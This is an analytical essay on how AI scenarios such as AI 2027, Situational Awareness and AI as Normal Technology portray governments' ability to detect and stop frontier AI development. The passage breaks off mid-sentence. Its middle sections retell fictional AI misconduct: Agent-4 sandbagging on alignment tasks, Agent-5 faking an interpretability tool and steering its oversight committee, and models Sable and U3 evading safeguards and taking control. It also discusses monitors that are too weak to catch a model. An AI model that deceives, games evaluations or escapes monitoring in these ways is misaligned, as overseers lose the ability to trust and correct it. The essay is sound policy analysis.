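# What AI scenarios assume about governments' ability to see and stop frontier AI development

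## Four things a state must be able to do, and the scenarios that disagree about them

An AI scenario is an account of how AI could develop over the coming years and how it could affect the world. Some scenarios are stories told month by month, and others are essays that argue for a general picture. The best-known recent ones concern frontier developers, also called "labs", which are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Events in these scenarios usually depend on whether and when a lab builds superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at practically every mental task.

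Governments appear in all of these scenarios, mostly in supporting roles. A scenario in which a president shuts a project down, or in which nobody in the capital notices it, depends on assumptions about what officials know of the work inside a lab, whether they understand what it means, how fast they decide, and whether anyone obeys them. These assumptions can determine the ending as much as those about chips or algorithms.

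### Five accounts of the future

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* (2025) with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It is a forecast in story form, in which AI systems take over the research at a fictional American company and superintelligence follows within months. They call it "not a recommendation or exhortation". 2027 was their single most likely year, but their median dates were later, and they thought that year's progress could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster.

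*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay series, had already presented a similar case as an argument in June 2024. It held that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and that the US government would be running some kind of AI project of its own by 2027 or 2028. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, has a financial interest in the subject. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) lists him as the founder of an investment firm that focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability in all areas. Both works belong to the fast-takeover stories, in which AI-driven research produces superintelligence within months or a few years and people may lose control of it.

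The rival accounts and replies are counter-scenarios. One is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet, that its effects will take decades to spread, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They offer this view as a description of present AI, a prediction and a prescription.

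Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded to *AI 2027* in a July 2025 essay, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted with comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin sets aside the dispute over timelines and disputes the scenario's last step, arguing that defensive technologies would also advance and deny the leading AI an easy victory. He calls his arguments speculative and would still prefer superintelligence to arrive later.

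In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. This one is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the two countries would carry out a "verified slowdown", and labs would keep nothing secret except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

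This difference in purpose affects how much readers can infer from a scenario's portrayal of government. A forecast that shows officials failing is a prediction that they will fail, whereas *Plan A* depicts the competent officials its authors want and consider plausible enough to aim for.

### From training run to release

A lab builds a frontier model in stages. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict text, roughly an internet's worth of it, and picks up a great deal of knowledge. In post-training, the developer teaches the network to follow instructions and keep to a written specification of how it should behave, then trains it on tasks such as programming. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the expert-written International AI Safety Report, notes that improvements in capability come increasingly from post-training. Because a developer can keep improving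 a model months after its pretraining ended, it is harder for outsiders to tell when a new model exists.

The company also tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and may let outsiders do the same before release, which is called pre-deployment testing. Its own staff can use the model before it is released to the public, or without it ever being released, which is called internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how much the internal version can differ from the one customers get. Labs often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and may let a model read the company's code, change experimental code and launch training runs.

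Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, prefer a wider definition that covers any model doing privileged work in the lab, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if the public can use it too. Under the narrower definition, a model stops counting once it goes on sale, although its work inside the lab continues and outsiders still cannot see it. Charnock and colleagues also collect details that companies have revealed in passing. Anthropic's staff used the Mythos Preview model widely during the later stages of its development and reported an average fourfold gain in productivity. OpenAI's researchers used their coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of its next versions.

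A lab can have a working model for months before releasing it to the public. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI reported spending six months on for safety research, risk assessment and further refinement before release. The paper also reports interviews about future models. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. One thought a lab would train a large model, never sell it, and use it to teach cheaper ones. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) likewise see strong strategic and economic reasons for a company to keep its best systems internal for as long as they are in use.

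A few months of private use before release would hardly concern a government for most products, but a lab can use an AI that does AI research to speed up its own work during that time. *AI 2027* measures this speedup with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, a lab makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without the AI's help. Six months of private use would then produce nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress, and a multiplier of three would produce eighteen. The multiplier excludes gains from more computing power, which *AI 2027* estimates at about half of all AI progress, and it doesn't show how soon diminishing returns set in. A regulator who first sees a model on release day may therefore be studying a predecessor of the model the lab is using by then.

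Observers disagree about how large the multiplier will get. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gathered experts to discuss the question in July 2025. Its report noted that some observers saw AI's growing part in research as a sign that full automation was coming, with a rapid acceleration that could leave people less able to understand or control the result, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. A year later, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies supported the first view in an open letter. According to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the letter implies that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, and it urges the US government to build the capacity to "pace" that research through international coordination. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to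 this focus on research speed, because they think AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people put it to use in the world, so the speed of progress inside a lab has no direct bearing on AI's effects.

### Observing, judging, deciding, enforcing

The employees asked for state capacity, the practical ability to get something done. A government can lack it even when it has all the laws it needs. For frontier AI, state capacity has four parts.

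Observing means finding out which models a lab has, what they can do, and what jobs the staff have given them. Judging means working out what those facts imply, especially whether a strange test result is a curiosity or the start of an emergency. Deciding means that someone with the authority to do so makes a choice that binds the rest of the government. Enforcing means carrying out that choice, which requires stopping the training run and preventing it from restarting there or in another building.

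Proposals for strengthening the state tend to address these same four abilities. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US federal government could detect and respond to AI emergencies, and makes ten recommendations. Regular interviews with lab employees, and resident inspectors like those used in nuclear safety, would help the government observe. Training in threat modelling and in forecasting capabilities would help it judge. Clear "triggers" for emergency plans and a clear division of labour among agencies would help it decide, and drills would test whether it can respond. In one of the paper's hypothetical emergencies, a small gap could be fatal, because lab employees who know something is wrong and are willing to warn the government don't know whom to call.

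A government can have three of the four abilities and still fail. For example, a small country with a single frontier lab might have on-site inspectors who read the logs of every training run, a prime minister who can sign an order within the hour, and a grid operator who can cut off the data centre in minutes. Suppose the logs show that a new model has begun rewriting the code that will train its successor, and none of the inspectors can tell whether this is normal. They ask the only people who can, the lab's engineers, who are attached to the model and behind schedule. The engineers say it is normal, so no request reaches the prime minister. Hiring more inspectors with the same skills would have given the government more logs, but not the ability to interpret them.

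A government can have legal authority over AI developers without knowing what they are building. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would give regulators broad power to request a developer's code, data and model weights. But Kwon and Casper point out that regulators would first have to know which company to investigate, and a model used only inside a company gives them no sign that it exists. They describe the problem as circular because regulators need information to begin oversight but can compel it only through oversight. A government can also see models without having the legal authority to demand access. According to Charnock and colleagues, government testers in Britain and the United States have found weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards because the companies gave them access to versions that the public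 never saw. A government in that position can observe and judge models only as long as the company continues to give it access.

Willingness is a separate requirement, and harder to tell apart from capacity, since a government that cannot act looks much like one that does not want to. *Plan A* helps separate the two because it assumes that America is willing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of *Plan A*, explains that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals behave as they believably would. Even this ideal America cannot act at once, because the equipment for checking what goes on inside Chinese data centres, and for letting China check American ones, would take one to two years to get ready. Alexander thinks that if AI went from ordinary to overwhelming within a year or two, even a "nimble and competent government" would struggle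 to respond. Better motives would not fix the lack of capacity he describes, just as more inspectors would not help in a scenario where officials see the danger but are unwilling to stop.

### Response time

All four abilities take time to exercise, and the delays add up. A government's response time, T, is the sum

T = detect + understand + decide + enforce

where each term is the time that stage takes. Intervention works only if T is shorter than the time left before the harm becomes irreversible. Both clocks start when the danger arises, whether or not anybody has noticed it. Being quick enough does not guarantee success, since an order can be prompt and wrong, but being too slow guarantees failure.

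Because the terms add, T depends mostly on the longest one. A cabinet that learns to decide in a day instead of a week saves six days, which matters little if news of a model takes months to leave the lab. If one ability is missing altogether, its term has no upper limit and T is infinite, as it was for the small country with the baffled inspectors, despite its excellent figures for the other three stages.

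With the triggers that Wasil and colleagues recommend, governments make decisions in advance, so officials only have to confirm that the agreed condition has been met. A government could also save the time needed to understand a project by halting it on suspicion, but it would then halt harmless projects too. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a serious error. They argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic interventions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence will make things much worse.

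The scenarios disagree at least as much about the other side of the inequality, the time left before the harm becomes irreversible. In the fast-takeover stories this time is short and shrinks as AI speeds up the research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be long, because AI takes effect through organisations that change slowly. Buterin questions how soon the harm would become irreversible, since a world with better defences might survive an attack that is presented as final in the story. *Plan A* has governments lengthen the time left by treaty. It also expresses the hope that trustworthy AI forecasters will help politicians understand and decide, which would shorten T.

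The two sides are also linked. When a lab keeps a capable model internal, officials take longer to detect it because they can't hear about it from users, journalists or competitors. If the same model is speeding up the lab's research, the time left shrinks in the meantime.

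## What governments know and do in fast-takeover stories

In *AI 2027*, the US government learns of the decisive models early because the company building them, the fictional OpenBrain, tells it. OpenBrain starts out three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and at the story's turning point its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain builds a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, and each does more of the research that produces the next one. The passages about the government are scattered among others about research and espionage, but in date order they give a fairly detailed forecast of how Washington would behave.

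### From the first contract to the leaked memo

The government's relationship with OpenBrain begins as procurement in late 2026, when the Department of Defense hires the company for cyber operations, data analysis and research. The contract is a flexible type called an Other Transaction agreement, which AI 2027 specifies for concreteness, without much confidence that it is the right legal form. The choice still matters, because the government later acquires several of its controls through additions to this contract rather than through new laws.

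In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of its algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that the model, if it escaped, might be able to copy itself onto other servers and survive there. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing Agent-2, though it also wants the model for its own research. Apart from Chinese spies, about 250 people know what Agent-2 can do. Two hundred of them work for OpenBrain, and only ten of those work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. The other fifty are federal officials. Fifteen work in the White House and ten each in the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. Only five work in the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, which has since been renamed.

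OpenBrain briefs the National Security Council, the Pentagon and US AISI in February as a precaution, because the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now" and might find out anyway. According to a footnote, Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to intervene. OpenBrain also hopes for favours, such as less red tape, help with security and federal action to override state AI laws.

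The officials are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, behind whatever crisis is current. Someone mentions nationalising the company, and a staffer writes a memo with options ranging from business as usual to a full takeover. The president defers to his advisers from the technology industry, who warn that a takeover would destroy what makes the company valuable. He settles for extra security requirements in the contract. These come too late to stop China from stealing the model, and after the theft the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team.

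By May the president and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3, which has automated coding. They agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about what that implies. The contract now requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. This pushes out some foreigners, some people with suspect political views, and some employees who sympathise with AI safety and might therefore become whistleblowers.

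America's allies know far less. OpenBrain promised to share models with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) before deployment, but it defined deployment as external deployment only. Because it has not released Agent-2 or Agent-3, it can keep its promise while telling the UK government nothing about them. UK AISI's testers can't examine either model, however skilled they are. A duty to disclose internal deployment, like the one Charnock and colleagues discuss, would have closed this loophole.

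Before releasing a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, in July, OpenBrain gives outside evaluators a week with it. One of them trains it further on public biological data and finds it frighteningly good at teaching amateurs to design a bioweapon. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. The release goes ahead anyway, on the grounds that the model resists misuse as long as it runs on OpenBrain's own servers. Rival companies, which can no longer compete, call for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but by then OpenBrain has the president's backing.

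Officials had easily dismissed a research speedup of two or three times, but by August the speedup is about 25 times and the White House is alarmed. It tightens restrictions on chip exports, orders OpenBrain to reduce its internet connections, and wiretaps the company's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. It also draws up contingency plans to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Cold War-era law that lets the executive direct private companies for national defence. Under these plans the government would give OpenBrain the data centres of its American competitors, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. The Pentagon prepares plans for strikes on Chinese data centres.

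A much smaller group of officials considers what to do if an AI goes rogue. They think this is unlikely, but they agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for data centres "where anything suspicious is detected". The president, who is used to flatterers, wonders whether the AIs are really on America's side. OpenBrain tells him that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient, and nobody in the story gives him a second opinion.

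In September, Agent-3 is testing Agent-4, a newer model that is better at AI research than any human. Agent-3 finds that random noise improves Agent-4's performance on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been holding back on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The human alignment researchers circulate a memo about the findings, and the safety team asks the company's leaders to shelve the model until the team can run more tests. Nobody uses the emergency shutdown system. No official is shown reading the memo before October, when a whistleblower gives it to the *New York Times*.

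### The Oversight Committee

The leak alerts Congress and allied governments, which the arrangement had kept out. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team, and many legislators call stopping AI their top priority. Allied governments realise that Washington had been placating them with glimpses of obsolete models. The White House worries about misalignment, job losses, and the power of a company whose aims may not match the country's, so it amends the contract again to set up an Oversight Committee that jointly manages the project.

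In AI 2027, several government employees sit on an Oversight Committee alongside OpenBrain's leadership. The White House considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts but backs off when employees protest. It then announces that OpenBrain had been out of control but that the government has now established proper oversight.

The contractual route is quick because it needs no legislation, but it gives the company seats on the committee meant to oversee it and gives Congress none. The committee also gets no testers of its own. It hears from the concerned researchers, who want OpenBrain to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a model that may be working against it. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is close behind, so slowing down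 would lose the lead unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or negotiates a last-minute treaty. As a compromise, the chief executive proposes more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The story doesn't specify how many seats the government holds or who voted which way, so a reader can't tell whether the officials were outvoted or helped form the majority. A summary by the AI Futures Project offers a hint, describing the decision-makers as OpenBrain's leaders and senior defence officials, who "stand to lose a lot of power" if they slow the research. By that account, the government's members have the same conflict of interest as the executives they are there to check.

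After the vote, oversight nominally continues. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and OpenBrain deploys it internally in November. Older models are supposed to monitor Agent-5, but it is cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and the company finds it hard to justify paying more for a less intelligent monitor. Most of the monitoring falls to Agent-2, which is far too weak to do it effectively, within a system that Agent-5 largely designed.

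Agent-5 also has access to the company's email and internal messages, and learns from them what kind of evidence would make the committee stop the project. It prevents such evidence from appearing and produces plenty of evidence that builds trust. In one example, it builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The committee responds by granting it more autonomy. By December, Cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult it directly, and almost everyone with access does so for hours a day.

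*AI 2027* argues in an appendix that its story would work even if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist, because the committee had already decided that things were probably fine. The story does require that all the committee's evidence pass through systems that Agent-5 can influence. In December, the government's physical power is still intact, and humans could probably shut Agent-5 down if they tried. In 2028, Agent-5 still needs formal permission for major decisions, but it nearly always gets it.

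### What the government does differently in the slowdown ending

In the other ending, public pressure and the members' own fears lead the committee to vote 6–4 to slow down and reassess. If the committee has the same members in both endings, two changed votes would explain the difference. The table compares the government's later choices in the two endings and includes the changes at OpenBrain that follow from the vote.

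| Matter | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4, October 2027 | Committee votes to continue using it | Committee votes to slow down, and OpenBrain later shuts it down |
| Outside expertise | The project keeps its ten or so alignment researchers | Several dozen outside researchers join them |
| Defense Production Act | The August plans stay unused | The president closes five rival projects and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain |
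| Oversight Committee | Gives Agent-5 more autonomy | Grows to include the president, must approve changes to the AIs' written rules, and can read the logs of their use |
| Slowdown deal with China | The president refuses one in November 2027 | Talks produce nothing in December, and in February 2028 the president chooses to race |

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain first cuts the link through which the copies of Agent-4 share memories. The enlarged alignment team then isolates older copies of the model and questions each one about its past research. The copies can no longer agree on a story, so they contradict one another, and their lies give OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The committee therefore had to slow the project on circumstantial evidence to get stronger evidence. A government that insisted on proof first would have ended up in the race ending.

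The president's use of the DPA depends on the consent of the rival companies' leaders. In return for positions in the merged project, they agree not to sue and accept token payments. According to an earlier footnote, the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" without such cooperation. The order also strengthens the leading project, so the committee's vote is the only government decision in either ending that slows OpenBrain down.

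The two governments behave alike in many other ways. Both presidents choose to race rather than slow down jointly with China, and both let AI direct an enormous military build-up in 2028. Congress passes no law to restrain OpenBrain in either ending, though in the slowdown ending it approves some payments to displaced workers. When an opposition candidate in the 2028 election demands that Congress control the AIs, the vice president replies that Congress would be much too slow, and most of the public accepts this.

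The problem of evidence returns even in the better ending of *AI 2027*. By April 2028 OpenBrain has a superintelligence, Safer-4, and AIs have written most of the safety case and the tests for it. OpenBrain's researchers know that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they will not find out in time. The committee is in much the same position as the one that trusted Agent-5, except that this AI happens to be aligned. *AI 2027* acknowledges that the ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions. The ending also leaves ten to twenty people in control of the most powerful technology in the world, and an appendix treats it as an open question whether they would ever give that control back.

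The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the same branching point and looked for the most likely way humans could stay in control. The vote to continue is therefore closer to their forecast of what a real committee would do, although they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and still made the vote narrow.

### How much state capacity the story allows

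The government in this story is unusually capable of enforcement, even allowing for the companies' cooperation, though the race ending can give the impression that governments can do nothing about AI. Over nine months, the administration vets a company's workforce, taps its phones, restricts its internet connections and puts officials into its management. In one ending, it also closes five of the country's largest AI projects within weeks.

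The government also decides quickly, forming the committee and holding the vote in the same month as the leak. But Agent-4 speeds up algorithmic progress about fifty-fold, to nearly a year of ordinary progress every week, so a four-week response gives the project almost four years' worth. Few real governments could respond much faster, so the story's pessimism is more about how little time officials have than about how slowly they act.

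The officials in AI 2027 are weakest at observing and judging, and the two weaknesses are connected. The president and a few dozen others learn about each new model months before the public does, but they learn about it from OpenBrain, and most of the others work on defence, security or politics. They therefore focus on security threats. In February they see a cyberweapon, and for most of the year they act mainly against Chinese theft. Some of their precautions also make them less able to judge the AIs. The security clearance process removes employees who care about AI safety, for fear of whistleblowers, and the AIs' misalignment later becomes public only through a whistleblower. In August the president rightly asks whether the AIs are loyal, but he can only ask the company that sells them.

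In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain recruits several dozen suitable outside researchers almost as soon as it looks for them, and they find evidence for what had only been suspected. The US government could have brought in such people at any time after January, since it already had a contract with OpenBrain and kept adding conditions to it. Five US AISI officials had also been informed, but the story never says whether they tested anything or anyone asked for their opinion.

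The outcome also depends on how committee members respond to what they know. The two endings share every event up to the vote, so the committee in each has the same memo, the same powers and the same rival two months behind. The government therefore has enough state capacity by October 2027 to reach the better ending. The endings differ in whether a couple of committee members are willing to give up a lead on ambiguous evidence. Better evidence would presumably have made those votes easier to win, which is the best reason to think that capacity matters in this story.

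*AI 2027* may overstate how much the government would know. Everything officials know before October depends on OpenBrain judging it safer to keep the White House informed. A company that feared nationalisation more than discovery might keep quiet. The fifty officials would then learn about Agent-2 when the public did, and most of the government storyline described above could not happen.

### Aschenbrenner's Project

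*Situational Awareness* gives the state a much larger role. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner says it is insane to suppose that Washington would let a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence, and compares this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expects the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and the government to start its own AGI project soon afterwards. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and they would develop superintelligence by 2030.

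Aschenbrenner thinks that what he calls the Project is more likely to be a joint venture between the labs, the big cloud companies and the government than an army program that employs the researchers. His model is the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Unlike OpenBrain's contract, the Project would involve Congress, which would have to appropriate trillions of dollars. Aschenbrenner notes that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the Project's key officials.

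Aschenbrenner instead expects officials to be persuaded by things everyone can see, such as enormous AI revenues and models that reason better than people with doctorates, and then by a frightening demonstration, perhaps an AI that hacks critical systems. Scientists, executives and officials would gradually come to agree that superintelligence is near. This works if the labs sell their best models or something close to them. If they keep them internal, as OpenBrain does, the visible signs lag behind the research and Washington finds out late. Aschenbrenner recognizes this risk and leaves open whether the government will understand what is happening a couple of years ahead or only once it is under way.

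Aschenbrenner supports his forecast with two precedents in which the government responded at very different speeds. In early 2020 American officials dismissed the danger of Covid, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The response to the atomic bomb was much slower. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939 and an official committee followed, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of 6,000 dollars. When the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, the American committee ignored the report for months. The full-scale effort began only that December, roughly two years after Einstein's letter. Aschenbrenner expects the critical period for AI to last a single year, with the situation changing every week. The government might just act in time if it moved as fast as it did over Covid, but it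 would miss the whole period if it took as long as it did over the bomb.

In both precedents, the state mobilised against an outside threat. The Project would have to do that and also restrain itself. Aschenbrenner imagines its leaders looking at ambiguous safety measurements and wondering whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence arrives that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* faces nearly the same dilemma. Aschenbrenner doesn't claim that the government would handle it well. He predicts that it will be "incredibly late and hamfisted", and isn't confident that it would be competent even then. But he argues that startups under commercial pressure would do worse, that regulation would be too slow, and that American institutions at least have a long record of keeping control of terrible weapons. He is most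 confident that the state will take charge, a step the president in *AI 2027* hesitates over. He is as unsure as *AI 2027* is about whether officials can judge what they see.

The idea has spread further than most scenarios do. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a project could be set up and secured, credits his essay with bringing the idea into the mainstream. It also notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes government control and proposes seven safety features, which suggests that putting the state in charge leaves much of the safety problem unsolved.

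So far, the US government has mostly not acted as Aschenbrenner predicted. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compares Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events up to 21 May 2026 and finds that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, while most of the political ones were not. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not invoked the Defense Production Act for any such project. It had also loosened export controls where Aschenbrenner wanted them tighter. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later. The results still count against the assumption that a government's response will keep pace with the technology once the signs are visible, since by Dubach's account the signs had largely appeared.

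### Takeovers that begin where no official is looking

In other stories, the state has a much smaller role. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, which the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer published in February 2025, a model named U3 gains control of the company that built it before turning to the outside world. It later draws the United States and China into a war, in which the two governments use their considerable power against each other. The race ending of *AI 2027* has a milder version, in which Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart each persuade their own side that the other side is building terrifying weapons.

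Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Kraus (2025) reviews in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. The middle part of the book tells an extinction story. According to SuperSummary's study guide, it opens in the near future, when a company called Galvanic finishes training a reasoning model called Sable. The story then pits the model against its developer's safeguards.

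Yudkowsky and Soares made those safeguards fairly good. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that they gave Galvanic AI supervisors and honeypots (staged opportunities for a model to misbehave) so that readers would not put the outcome down to cynicism about AI companies. Sable still gets past them. Yudkowsky and Soares also regard their plot as slow. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have skipped straight to superintelligence.

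This is a worse position for a government than the one in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's researchers had a memo that officials could have read in September. If a model has deceived its own developer, officials who depend on that developer for information can't learn of the deception from it, however early and often it briefs them. Making decisions faster would not solve this. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* that putting the state in charge of the lab would not help either. A government actor might stay in control for longer before slipping up, they write, but this "wouldn't matter in the long run".

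Yudkowsky and Soares allow one exception, in which humanity stops building such systems. Officials would then not have to judge whether a particular model is safe, a task the Oversight Committee fails at and Aschenbrenner has doubts about. But governments would have to find every project capable of producing a Sable, including those in other countries, and shut them all down before any succeeds. Yudkowsky and Soares expect very little from governments as supervisors of superintelligence, yet their remedy would require more enforcement than anything the governments in *AI 2027* attempt.

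## What slow-diffusion and defensive counter-scenarios expect of governments

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to regulate AI when somebody puts it to use, rather than shut any project down. Most of this work would fall to agencies that already exist, such as those that approve medical devices or certify aircraft. The approach is less drastic than the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, but it requires a great many officials to do ordinary jobs well for decades.

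### The normal-technology argument, step by step

*AI as Normal Technology* ranges widely, but its case about government comes down to five steps and a conclusion.

1. AI does most of its good and harm when people use it, so the speed of adoption matters more than the speed of research.
2. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are costly, and takes decades to work through an economy.
3. Institutions therefore have time to notice problems and adapt.
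4. Organisations can control AI at the point of use, because no AI will be much more capable than people who have AI to help them.
5. Limits on who may build powerful models are hard to enforce, and a society that relies on them has little to fall back on when they fail.

Slow-diffusion and defensive counter-scenarios call for governments to regulate uses of AI sector by sector and prepare society to withstand harm, while leaving model development largely alone.

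The second step has the most evidence behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as tools for assessing criminal risk, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. The health-software company Epic tried a more complex tool for detecting sepsis, which did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working practices around it. The journalist Derek Thompson rejects much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about safety but accepts this economic part of their argument. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor report that he based this on average American growth, unemployment below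 5 per cent, and job gains even in some occupations that looked easy to automate.

They borrow methods for controlling AI in use from other branches of engineering. They prefer audits before and during use, monitoring that calls in a human when a system behaves oddly, and fail-safes like the circuit breakers that halt trading, which regulators adopted after the Flash Crash of 2010. They don't want a person to approve every action an AI takes, because the approver tends to start approving everything without checking, or else the firm loses business to a less careful one. Liability can make firms pay for harm afterwards, although it is often uncertain what caused the harm.

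Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of successful sector regulation is the self-driving car. Several state and federal regulators set standards, gathered evidence and kept the power to revoke a licence. Cruise, one of the more aggressive companies, lost its licence and fell behind the more careful Waymo. Their counterexample is social media. Researchers still can't agree on which harms to blame on recommendation algorithms, competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on those algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, so even on their account sector regulation will sometimes fail.

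A government that followed this advice would need agencies with enough technical staff to audit AI in medicine, finance or transport. It would also need a system for reporting accidents, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and money for research into how people actually misuse AI. It would not need to watch training runs, count chips, license developers or decide whether a model is secretly disloyal. It could take several years to respond, because most of the harm would build up over decades.

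This leaves two gaps, and the fast-takeover stories depend on both. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, which they think needs a separate analysis, whereas in *AI 2027* the Defense Department is an early customer of OpenBrain. They also identify no sector regulator for the lab itself. Letting a model run a company's AI research is a very consequential use, but most of the usual causes of slow adoption are missing, because the company is the only adopter, already has the expertise, and needs nobody else's agreement.

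Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually. They also think an AI must prove reliable in unimportant jobs before anyone gives it important ones, so an AI that misbehaves will do so early and its makers will redesign it. They regard deception by AI as "a mere engineering problem". Starting an AI in unimportant jobs works well if it misunderstands its instructions, but less well if it deceives its overseers, as Agent-5 does.

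Narayanan and Kapoor's advice also requires governments to know more about the labs than its emphasis on how AI is used suggests. They want governments to promote competition and openly released models, but cautiously, and with "readiness to change course if the trajectory of AI changes". A government can change course only if it notices that the trajectory has changed, and if AI research did start to accelerate out of control, the first signs would probably appear inside a company. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements for developers, which would help, but they say little about how companies use their own models internally.

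### Resilience, and why governments neglect it

Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" to mean a system's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as export controls, licences for developers, or a ban on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. To protect against bioweapons, a nonproliferation policy would restrict models that might help a terrorist, while a resilience policy would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, whether or not the terrorist had used AI.

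The 2026 essay makes clear that slow diffusion offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker can use a new tool at once even if a hospital needs years to reorganise itself around it. The case for resilience therefore rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. Narayanan and Kapoor think that defenders, with preparation, can usually gain more. Software that finds security flaws far faster than people can has been free to download for years, and it became mainly a defensive tool. They admit that earlier transitions were painful. For a time, teenagers could take down leading shopping sites and search engines.

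Thompson had argued that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify "extraordinary" government action. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

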